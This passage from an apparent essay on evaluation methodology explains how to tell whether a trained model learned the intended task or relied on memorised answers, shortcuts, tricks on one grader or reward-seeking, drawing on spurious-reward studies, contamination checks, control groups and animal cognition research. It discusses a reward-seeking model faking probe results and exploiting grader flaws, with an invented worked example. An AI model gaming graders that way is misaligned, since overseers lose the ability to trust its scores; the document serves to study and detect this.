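Fine-tuning changes the model, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a *linear probe*, which leaves the model frozen and estimates the force as a weighted sum of the model's internal values. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model's estimates. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance, but not mass, harder to read from the model's internal values.

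Internò and colleagues blame the model's failure on the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has one star, but it explains less about the larger test, where the stars' masses varied and the model still failed.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe on a frozen network estimated the energy of the gas with an average error of about 140 percent. After full fine-tuning, the error was about 18 percent, apparently because fine-tuning had taught the network something it hadn't learned before.

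Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit model didn't learn Newton's law, but attribute this to Vafa and colleagues' training setup, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its internal map of space was rough, and a model that can't measure distance accurately can't apply an inverse-square law.

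Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on plain coordinates with some noise added, and varied how many past positions the model could use. They then read out quantities with linear probes. The table gives the best R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The model represented forces when it was given two positions, which are all Newton's laws require. Its predictions were more accurate when it was given a hundred, but it made them by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. If the designers wanted the model to learn Newton's law, then fitting ellipses was a proxy that scored higher than using the law when the model had a long history of positions.

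These results also weaken the first objection. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, and Liu and colleagues found a higher R² for force in a model that mainly represented ellipses. The tests differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but reading force from a frozen model doesn't show that the model relies on force. Vafa and colleagues make a similar point about linear probes, which may find several quantities in a network without showing which ones it uses.

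### Using a test of new learning

In an ordinary test, a reward-seeker can give whatever answer it thinks the tester wants. This is harder in the Othello probe because the labels are random and the tester isn't looking for a particular answer to a new case. To fake the result, a model would have to work out which sequences the tester considers equivalent and label them consistently across separate copies.

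The protection is incomplete, since a model that reasons about how training will change it might also learn selectively. More importantly, the probe tests a model's knowledge, not its goals, so a reward-seeker may learn a new programming language as fast as an equally skilled honest model.

The amount of new data can also determine the result. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples in the Othello probe from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for distinguishing state rose from 0.36 to 0.85, but its score for respecting state fell from 0.86 to 0.58, moving it from first to third among the five networks on that measure. Given enough data, a model can learn the new task from scratch, as the supernova network seems to have done, and its earlier learning no longer matters. A tester should therefore measure performance at several amounts of data, starting with none,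 and report all the results.

Fast learning may also come from pretraining rather than the training under study. Suppose a developer trains a language model to predict orbits, then finds that it learns to predict forces from ten examples. The model's pretraining data probably included many physics textbooks, so the tester needs to know how fast the model learned to predict forces when it had not yet been trained on orbits.

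Slow learning is also ambiguous. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have failed only to recognise that it applied. A vague hint, like the one some students got with the doctor's problem, would help show whether this was why they did poorly.

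## Baselines and controls

A score on a transfer test shows what training added only if the tester knows what the learner would have scored without that training. Testers usually find this out with an *untrained control*, a learner that takes the same test without the training under study. Researchers who omit this control often compare the score with random guessing instead, and can then report transfer that did not occur.

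### Above chance without training

In experiments on artificial grammar learning, psychologists use a small set of rules to generate strings of letters, such as MSSVS and VXRR. People memorise some of these strings without knowing about the rules. The psychologists then tell them that there are rules, and ask them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. Half of the new strings do, so guessing gets 50 percent right.

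In the transfer version, the test uses different letters, so MTVVVM might appear as BDCCCB. People typically sorted 55 to 60 percent of these strings correctly. Arthur Reber, who began this line of research in the 1960s, took such results as evidence that people had learned the abstract structure behind the letters.

In *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Redington and Chater (1996) objected that almost none of these studies had an adequate control group. In some experiments, people with no training had done just as well as trained people. They scored 56 percent in one study, 57 percent in Redington and Chater's own earlier work, and as much as 60 percent in unpublished results from the psychologist Zoltan Dienes. In three other studies, untrained people scored at about chance.

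An untrained person can beat chance by noticing which strings look odd. In the standard set of 50 test strings, all 25 that follow the rules start with M or V, while 8 of the 25 that break them start with another letter. Someone who rejects those 8 and guesses on the other 42 will average 58 percent correct. Redington and Chater found that 6 of the 8 were among the 10 rule-breaking strings that untrained participants rejected most easily.

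A control group can also score too low. People who have seen no earlier strings have little reason to study the new ones carefully, and some may answer at random. Redington and Chater therefore suggest a crossover design, in which two groups learn different grammars and then sort the same mixture of strings from both. Each group serves as the other's control, and both have a reason to try. A third, untrained group shows whether the two kinds of string are easy to tell apart without training. If untrained people score below chance, trained people have to beat both chance and the control group, because they could beat the control group just by guessing.

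Some transfer remained under better controls. In an experiment by St. John and Shanks, trained people scored 59 percent with new letters and untrained people scored 51 percent. In a student project at Edinburgh, the scores were 60 and 47 percent. Redington and Chater concluded that the effect is probably real, although several published reports of it had no control group and so could not establish it.

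### Real transfer without abstract rules

Even real transfer to new letters doesn't show that people learned abstract rules. Redington and Chater demonstrated this with simple programs that stored only two- or three-letter fragments of the training strings. Given a test string in new letters, a program tried to match each new letter to one old letter so that every fragment of the string matched a stored one. It accepted the string if it succeeded. A program that had stored only the pairs VX and XV would accept BFBF, because B could stand for V and F for X, but reject BFFB, because no stored pair repeats a letter.

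The programs were run on materials from experiments by Brooks and Vokey, St. John and Shanks, Whittlesea and Dorken, and Altmann and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of strings they sorted correctly after a change of letters or other symbols.

| Materials | People | Program with pairs | Program with triples, including which ones start and end strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Vokey | 56 | 50 | 67 |
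| St. John and Shanks | 59 | 50 | 72 |
| Whittlesea and Dorken, experiment 5 | 53 | 50 | 67 |
| Altmann and colleagues, experiment 1 | 55 | 51 | 66 |
| Altmann and colleagues, experiment 4 | 65 | 52 | 59 |

The programs gained little from pairs, but with triples they beat people on most of the materials. This shows that someone could reach the human scores by memorising fragments during training and working out during the test which new letters correspond to which old ones. It doesn't show that people use this method, because the programs remembered every fragment perfectly and people don't.

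A coding agent that still fixes bugs after a tester has renamed every file and function doesn't depend on the old names, but it may have stored fragments of old solutions and matched the new names to them. To find out, the tester needs cases where the fragments are familiar but the overall solution is wrong. Knowlton and Squire did something similar with letter strings. People had seemed to accept new strings because the strings resembled whole strings from training, but when Knowlton and Squire made the fragments equally common in similar and dissimilar strings, the effect of resemblance disappeared.

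### Brain training and its control groups

The largest body of evidence on controls comes from cognitive training, which tries to improve general mental abilities through memory exercises, video games, music or chess. People who take the same test twice often do better the second time, so researchers compare two groups' gains:

effect = (trained after − trained before) − (control after − control before)

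A *difference-in-differences* subtracts the control group's gain from the trained group's gain. If the trained group rises from 50 to 58 and the control group from 51 to 56, the effect is 8 − 5, or 3 points. Dividing the effect by the spread of scores before training puts studies that used different tests on the same scale.

The result depends on what the control group does. A *passive* control group only takes the tests, so its members have no reason to expect an improvement. An *active* control group does some other demanding activity, which should give its members expectations similar to those of the trained group. Comparing the trained group with an active group helps remove placebo effects.

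*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of other meta-analyses. It covered 332 samples with 21,968 participants. The table gives average effects in standard deviations. The near-transfer figures show the effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks. The far-transfer figures show the effect of all the programmes on abilities such as reasoning and language.

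| Studies included | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Publication bias arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The corrections estimate what the average effect would be without this bias, partly by checking whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. After both adjustments, an effect remained for near transfer but not for far transfer.

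The estimate is exactly zero partly because Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero when there was no evidence of a positive effect. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this choice, since the far-transfer average was only 0.04 with active controls and no correction.

Barnett and Ceci's objection to averaging different kinds of far transfer is also weaker here, because Sala and colleagues found that chance could explain all the variation between the averages for different programmes and age groups. However, the typical study had only about 20 people per group, which makes real differences hard to detect.

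In *Quantifying the Difference Between Active and Passive Control Groups in Cognitive Interventions*, Au, Gibson and colleagues (2020) dispute the importance of active controls. They combined 42 studies that had used both active and passive control groups. Training had an effect of 0.25 compared with the active groups and 0.31 compared with the passive ones. Compared directly, the two kinds of control group differed by 0.058, which could easily be chance. They conclude that either placebo effects are very small in this field or the active controls were too poorly designed to capture them.

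In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues mixed near with far transfer and counted undemanding activities as active controls. They also criticise a second analysis in the same paper, a meta-analysis of 34 meta-analyses, because some of the 34 included the same studies.

The two sides' figures for the control groups are closer than the argument suggests. The standard error in Au and colleagues' direct comparison was 0.044, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.14. That range includes the 0.08 drop in the far-transfer average when it was restricted to active controls. A difference of 0.08 is small next to a near-transfer effect of 0.30, but it is two thirds of a far-transfer effect of 0.12. A tester who expects a small effect therefore needs a better control group than one who expects a large effect.

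A control group can also be too strict. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of a 2020 meta-analysis of music training by Sala and Gobet, found a significant effect of 0.234 where they had reported none. It argues that they left out near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. For example, if a control group studies language and then takes a language test, music training shows a benefit only if its far transfer exceeds the near transfer from the language lessons. The tester should therefore check how close both the training and the control activity are to the test.

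### The model before training

Researchers can keep an exact copy of a model from before the training under study, which makes a better control than any group of people. Comparing it with the trained model is fair only if both get the same prompt, tools and number of attempts.

The prompt alone can produce a large apparent gain. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, scored 19.4 percent higher with an irrelevant prompt than with its default prompt on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the same model did much worse when they put each problem into the official chat format, which it had never been trained to use. Reinforcement learning in that format then raised its score, but largely just to the level it had reached without the format.

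Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar criticism of several reports of gains from reinforcement learning. They argue that if researchers say training improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

The number of attempts matters because a model can solve a problem by chance. A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts has a 56 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Giving the trained model 16 attempts and the original model one would therefore make the training look very effective even if it did nothing.

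Untrained people can learn about a grammar from the test strings. A model's parameters don't change during a test, but the model can pick up patterns from earlier questions if they are still in its prompt or in notes it has kept. The tester can prevent this by starting a new session for every question.

### Rewards that carry no information

Comparing a model before and after training shows the total effect of training, but not how much of that effect came from the reward. To measure that, the tester needs something like an active control group, in which another copy of the model is trained for just as long on the same problems, but with a reward unrelated to whether its answers are right.

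In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how much difference this control can make by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with several kinds of reward.

| What the reward depended on | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer used as the key | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Format of the answer | 13.8 |

Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, but training with random rewards raised it by 21.4, so having correct rewards added only 7.7. Without the random-reward control, a reader would credit the correct rewards with all 29.1 points. The difference-in-differences formula also gives 7.7. Since the two copies started out identical, their scores before training cancel, leaving the difference between their final scores.

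A random reward can change a model because the training algorithm, to keep training stable, stops rewarding changes that would make a token much more or less likely in one update. Wu and colleagues explain the effect with a limit of 20 percent in either direction. If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, the algorithm on average pushes the probability back up if it falls below 0.4 and back down if it rises above 0.6, so there is little overall drift. If the token starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can fall below the lower limit but never reach the upper one. On average, the algorithm therefore only pushes the probability up, and tokens that were already likely become more likely.

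A later version of *Spurious Rewards* also attributes the effect to this bias. For example, training strengthened the model's habit of working through problems by writing computer code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the model wrote code in about 65 percent of its answers before training on uninformative rewards and in more than 90 percent afterward. Scores on MATH-500 rose along with the use of code.

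When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, random rewards did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. Comparing against a control that gets worse can overstate the benefit of training, as can comparing against untrained people who score below chance. If correct rewards leave a model's score unchanged and random rewards lower it by 6 points, the difference is an apparent benefit of 6 points, even though the correctly rewarded model learned nothing useful. The correctly rewarded copy should therefore beat both the randomly rewarded copy and the original model.

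The crossover design also works for models. A tester could train one copy of a model to fix Python bugs and another to solve logic puzzles, then test both copies on both tasks. If each copy improves only on the task it was trained on, the training probably taught it something specific to that task. If both copies improve equally on both tasks, they may just have learned to lay out their answers properly.

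### Questions the model has already seen

Another explanation for the gains from random rewards, proposed by Wu and colleagues, is that the model had seen the MATH-500 problems and their answers during pretraining. They gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B exactly completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7.

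The table shows how often two models completed a problem exactly when given the first 60 percent of it.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in 2024, so it could not have been trained on the last two sets. It correctly answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama.

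This test also needs a control. Given 80 percent of each problem, Llama completed 17.8 percent of MATH-500 exactly, but it also completed 10 percent of the newer AIME 2025 problems, presumably because the last few words of a question are often easy to guess. The gap between the models, and between old and new problems, is therefore what suggests memorisation. A low completion rate also doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, since a model may have been trained on a translation or a discussion of the solution that doesn't contain the exact wording.

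To see whether random rewards help with problems the model can't have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. They trained each model on 700 of these and tested it on 300 more. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, it improved slightly and unreliably on the 5-step problems, and this gain faded on the 10-step ones.

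Wu and colleagues conclude that memorised answers, rather than strong mathematical ability, explain the gains on MATH-500. The completion results do show that the model had memorised much of the benchmark. But the arithmetic experiment changed the task and the reward as well as using unseen problems. Long decimal calculations need different skills from competition mathematics, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. A more convincing test would give new competition problems of similar difficulty to the copies that improved on MATH-500.

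Later papers have not fully settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. But a model might still have memorised the test problems, so a tester has to check both sets. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the model that switch it from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the answer might also have changed by chance or because the model learned something.

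Memorisation makes it hard to know how far a "far" test is from the training task. Suppose a developer trains a model on algebra and its score on a chemistry test rises by 15 points. If the chemistry questions and answers were in the pretraining data, the training may only have made the model better at recalling the answers or writing them in the right format. Comparing it with the original model doesn't rule this out, because the original would have memorised the same material but been worse at reproducing it. Comparing it with a copy trained on random rewards helps, since that training may also improve recall, but the two kinds of training may not improve recall of the same material.

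Possible memorisation complicates some of the earlier comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in the Qwen3 models, so recalled answers may account for part of Qwen3-14B-Base's large gains on AIME 2024. When outsiders don't know what a model was pretrained on, the safest test of far transfer uses questions written after its training data were collected, though only the questions are then certain to be new.

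### How many questions a test needs

Small effects need very large tests. Suppose a trained model scores 58 percent and its control 57 percent, each on its own random sample of *n* questions. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

SE = √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ *n* + 0.57 × 0.43 ÷ *n*).

A difference of one percentage point equals two standard errors when the standard error of the difference is 0.005, which requires about 20,000 questions per model. Even with that many, a true difference of one point would reach that threshold only about half the time. Reaching it 80 percent of the time requires about 38,000 questions per model. A full difference-in-differences with four independently measured scores doubles these numbers. Larger effects require far fewer questions, and about 200 per model are enough for a difference between 50 and 60 percent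 to equal two standard errors.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise. If the models differ on only 10 percent of questions, about 4,000 questions are enough for a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy to equal two standard errors.

Repeated attempts at one question are not a substitute for more questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and 16 attempts at each give 480 answers. These answers measure precisely how well a model does on those 30 problems, but provide much less evidence of how it would do on others. Redington and Chater criticised grammar experiments for a similar mistake. Researchers gave every participant the same strings and drew conclusions about the grammar as a whole, but the effect might have come from a few unusual strings, such as MTV, which followed the rules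 and was also the name of a television channel.

Two copies of a model trained in the same way can end up with different scores because of chance events during training, and adding test questions does not measure this variation. The tester should train several copies with the real reward and several with an uninformative one, then check whether the gap between the groups is large compared with the differences within them.

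Studies of people have often been far too small. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study with 20 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3, it would need about 175 people per group. Significant results from small studies also tend to exaggerate the effect, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance.

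### Ceilings, late choices and reused questions

A large test can still miss an effect if the questions are too easy. Suppose training raises a model's score from 40 to 60 percent on near cases and from 96 to 98 percent on far ones. The far gain is a tenth of the near gain in points, but the model had only 4 points left to gain and got half of them. Questions that are too hard can also hide differences, because two models that both score zero may have learned different amounts. The tester should try the questions on the original model first and keep mostly those that are moderately hard for it.

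The tester has to choose which results to report before seeing any from the trained model. A tester who tries 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one apparent effect even if training did nothing. Reporting only the tests that showed an effect would be misleading. Picking the subjects where the original model did worst and reporting how much those scores improved would be just as misleading, because some of the low scores were bad luck and would have risen anyway.

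People can also easily find explanations for patterns that are only chance. Gobet and Sala describe an example from the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, a table of 30 simulated correlations between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. A computer generated all 30 from a single true correlation of 0.33 and assigned the types of organisation at random. The results still range from −0.10 to 0.56, and 83 percent of those assigned to large organisations are significant, compared with 50 percent of those assigned to small ones. A reader who didn't know how the table was made could easily build a theory about large organisations from it.

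A tester should therefore write down in advance the questions, the control, the number of training runs, the main comparison, and which tests count as near transfer and which as far. The last of these matters because moving a few results from one category to the other can create or remove an effect, as the dispute over music training shows. Patterns noticed later are still worth following up, but with new questions.

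A transfer test stops measuring transfer once developers use it to improve the model. If they find that a coding agent fails when the cause of a bug is three functions away, and then train it on such bugs, a good score on those cases shows only that the agent learned to handle the kind of bug it was trained on.

Developers can have a milder version of this problem without training on the questions. Suppose they test 20 versions of a model on 500 questions and keep the best. If every version has a true score of 50 percent and the errors are independent, the best one will score about 54 percent on average. To measure its real ability, the developers need a set of questions that played no part in the choice. Each time they use that set to choose another version, scores on it become a little less trustworthy. If they publish the questions, a later model's pretraining data may include them.

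## Reading the results together

Each kind of probe rules out some explanations of a high training score and leaves others open, so the tester has to compare the whole set of results with what each explanation predicts. The table lists these predictions for the five things a model may have learned, and for a sixth case that is easy to confuse with them, a model that aims at the intended task but has limited ability. The first three probes use the same grader as training. In the last column, "faster" means faster than the same model learned before the training under study.

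| What the model learned | Near variation | Far variation | Distinguishing case | Changed grader | Contrastive beliefs | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended task | Passes | Passes, with a gradual decline | Passes | Passes hidden tests, ignores a new flaw | No gap in the grader's favour | Faster |
| Remembered answers | Fails, often by giving an old answer | Fails | Fails | Passes where the remembered answer is right | No gap | No faster |
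| A surface shortcut | Passes | Passes while the shortcut works | Fails in the way the shortcut predicts | Passes where the shortcut gives the right answer | No gap | Faster only if the shortcut still works |
| A trick on one grader | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails hidden tests | No gap | No faster |
| Reward-seeking | Passes | Passes, with a gradual decline | Passes | Passes hidden tests, uses a new flaw if it finds one | Large gap in the grader's favour | Faster |
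| The intended aim, with limited ability | Mostly passes | Soon fails | May fail, with varied errors | Scores about the same, ignores a new flaw | No gap | Slightly faster |

A model that relies on a trick for one grader passes the first three probes as easily as a model that learned the task, because the trick works on any question. A model that fails a distinguishing case could fit any of three rows, and the tester has to look at its wrong answers to tell which one.

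A model may have learned a mixture of these, so the tester should compare the results with the table separately for each kind of case, such as small bugs and large ones.

### A worked case

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier examples scored 90 percent on Python bugs in training. Before running any probe, the tester decides which results to look for and estimates how likely each would be under each explanation. The numbers here are invented.

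| Probe | Result the tester looks for | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Near: new bugs in the training projects, with files and functions renamed | Fixes at least 70 of 100 | 84 |
| Far: JavaScript projects | Fixes at least 50 of 100 | 61 |
| Distinguishing: the cause is one function away from the line in the error message | Fixes at least 50 of 100 | 72 |
| Changed grader: hidden tests on those 72 repairs | At least 80% pass | 66 of 72, or 92% |
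| New learning: examples needed to reach 50% on an unfamiliar query language | At most half as many as the original model | 40, against 100 |
| Contrastive beliefs: the grader gap | At least 40 points in the grader's favour | 52 points |

The tester runs the contrastive test last because it requires training several extra copies of the agent. In the next table, the number before each arrow is the probability of the result if that explanation is true. The percentage after the arrow is the probability that the explanation is true once the tester has seen the result.

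| Result | Intended task | Remembered answers | Shortcut | Trick on one grader | Reward-seeking | Intended aim, limited ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any probe | 20% | 20% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Near | 0.9 → 25% | 0.1 → 3% | 0.9 → 32% | 0.9 → 19% | 0.9 → 6% | 0.7 → 15% |
| Far | 0.7 → 29% | 0.05 → under 1% | 0.7 → 37% | 0.7 → 22% | 0.7 → 7% | 0.2 → 5% |
| Distinguishing | 0.9 → 47% | 0.05 → under 1% | 0.05 → 3% | 0.9 → 35% | 0.9 → 12% | 0.4 → 3% |
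| Hidden tests | 0.8 → 73% | 0.5 → under 1% | 0.5 → 3% | 0.02 → 1% | 0.8 → 18% | 0.6 → 4% |
| New learning | 0.7 → 77% | 0.2 → under 1% | 0.2 → 1% | 0.2 → under 1% | 0.7 → 19% | 0.4 → 2% |
| Contrastive beliefs | 0.05 → 20% | 0.05 → under 1% | 0.05 → under 1% | 0.05 → under 1% | 0.8 → 79% | 0.05 → 1% |

To get each new row, the tester multiplies every percentage by its probability and rescales the products to add up to 100. After the near test, for instance, the intended task has 20 × 0.9 = 18 out of a total of 71, or 25 percent.

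The first five probes leave the odds of the intended task against reward-seeking at 4 to 1, where they started, because each result was equally probable under both. The probability of the intended task rose to 77 percent only because the other explanations became less probable. At this point the tester would reasonably believe that the agent learned to fix bugs. The grader gap, however, is 16 times as probable under reward-seeking as under the intended task, which turns the odds of 4 to 1 into 1 to 4. If the gap had been under 40 points, the probability of the intended task would have risen to about 91 percent.

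The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.05 in the last row, the chance that an agent with the intended aim would show such a large gap anyway. It might do so if, for example, the planted documents about the grader were more believable than the ones about users. If that chance is really 0.2, the last ratio is 4 and the two explanations come out exactly even. The tester could then plant a new flaw in the grader to distinguish between them.

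### When a failure misleads

If the agent had instead fixed fewer than half the bugs in the distinguishing case, the probability that it had learned the shortcut would have risen from 37 to 79 percent, and the probability that it had learned the intended task would have fallen from 29 to 7 percent. These figures assume that an agent that had learned the task would fail only one time in ten. If the testing program showed the agent only the file named in the error message, no agent could find a cause in another file, and the failure would not be evidence of what this one had learned.

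Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses this problem using Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies seem to know that unsupported objects fall, because in psychologists' puppet shows they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys, apparently because they can't control their hands well. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

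Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each based on an experiment with image-recognition networks.

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network call it a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers made the networks view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look more like a dog to people.
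- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks classify a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.
- Choose the task to suit each of them. People recognise a picture from a small patch until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks declined gradually on the same patches, but showed a sudden drop when researchers chose the patches to suit them.

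For the coding agent, the tester could have a skilled programmer try to fix the bugs with the same files and tools as the agent, and could let the agent submit repairs in the format it used in training. Extra demands like an unfamiliar format can hide what a model can do, as Hu and Frank showed in work cited by *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*.

Someone can explain away any failure by blaming the test, so the tester should name the suspected obstacle, remove it and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. In Firestone's example, researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks did little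 better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. They could judge whether shapes touched, and neither poor visual acuity nor a lack of suitable labels explained the failure.

One of Firestone's examples is weaker. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that networks could use shape all along and hadn't needed to. But the new training may have taught them to, so the result shows that this kind of network can learn to use shape without showing that the original networks had.

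### The logical problem

A success can also mislead, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. This problem has been part of a decades-long debate among psychologists and philosophers over whether chimpanzees understand what others see. Researchers call the ability to use information about another's mental states *mind-reading*.

In the 1990s, most researchers thought chimpanzees couldn't attribute mental states to others. Halina (2015) describes how opinion changed in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*. In the best-known early experiments, chimpanzees begging for food mostly ignored whether a person could see them. But those experiments required the chimpanzees to choose between two people, which took hundreds of trials to teach. Later researchers showed them one person at a time and found that they were more sensitive to whether the person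 could see. Other experiments found that chimpanzees competing for food took account of what their rivals could see.

A group led by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli replied that no experiment of this kind could show mind-reading, however well the chimpanzees did. This is the *logical problem*, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A chimpanzee can't observe another's seeing. It has to infer it from something visible, such as open eyes facing a banana.
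2. To predict what the other will do, it must also know that a rival who sees a banana usually takes it.
3. Anyone who knows that open eyes facing a banana mean seeing, and that seeing leads to taking, also knows that open eyes facing a banana lead to taking.
4. A chimpanzee that knew only this last rule, and had no idea of seeing, would make the same prediction.
5. Therefore its success is no evidence that it has an idea of seeing.

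Povinelli's side agrees that chimpanzees often do well at these tasks and act as if they knew what others can see. But a rule about visible behaviour predicts every success that mind-reading predicts.

### The goggles test

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way around the problem. Suppose a chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look alike from outside except for the colour of their rims, but it can see through only one pair. Two people then put the goggles on, and the chimpanzee chooses which person to beg from. It has never watched anyone wearing the goggles, so it can't have learned how wearers behave. If it begs from the person who can see, it must apparently be using its own experience of the goggles.

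Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) ran a version of the transfer test on infants in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*. Some 18-month-olds experienced a trick blindfold that looked opaque but could be seen through. When an adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object, these infants followed the turn more often than infants in the control groups.

Apes have done less well. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) gave 25 chimpanzees experience with masks that all looked opaque, though the chimpanzees could see through some of them. When a masked experimenter turned towards a toy, the chimpanzees looked in the same direction in about 60 percent of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. An earlier study with buckets and visors had also found no effect.

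Karg and colleagues then had chimpanzees compete with an experimenter for food. She sat behind two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw a chimpanzee reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a screen that the chimpanzees had seen through when it was open, but that looked opaque from their side once it was closed. The experimenter could still see through it. Eighteen chimpanzees chose the box with the opaque lid about 56 percent of the time, a small but statistically significant difference from the 50 percent expected by chance.

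The same animals had got at least 10 out of 12 right in training, when the experimenter's body faced one of the boxes, so they may have relied mostly on that visible cue. Karg and colleagues attribute the poorer results to the extra demands on memory, a performance explanation. It has some support, since the chimpanzees did no better when the second lid was plainly transparent. In the control test, the experimenter left the room and the preference for the opaque box disappeared. But that test also used the transparent lid, so it didn't check whether the chimpanzees disliked the screen for some other reason.

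In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues first let 47 apes experience a barrier as either opaque or see-through. The apes then watched a video in which a person saw an object go into one of two boxes and hid behind the same kind of barrier. While he was there, someone moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When he came back and reached between the boxes, apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box, where he would wrongly expect the object to be. Apes that knew it as see-through showed no preference. The two groups did not differ in where they looked first, and only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box.

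Two studies also raise doubts about using anticipatory looks to measure what infants understand. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the kind of test Kano and colleagues adapted doesn't reliably make two-year-olds predict what someone will do. A multi-lab study by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), found that the looks of 703 adults distinguished a person who knew something from one who didn't, but the looks of 521 toddlers did not do so as predicted. The study leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or the test hid it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result.

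Even a clear success might not have settled the matter. The philosopher Robert Lurz objects that a chimpanzee could learn that the goggles leave a clear line between an eye and an object, then apply a rule it already knew, that rivals take food to which they have a clear line. Karg and colleagues answer that the closed screen looked opaque to the chimpanzee when it chose, so the chimpanzee had to imagine the screen from the experimenter's side, or at least learn how the screen affected its own view and apply that to someone else.

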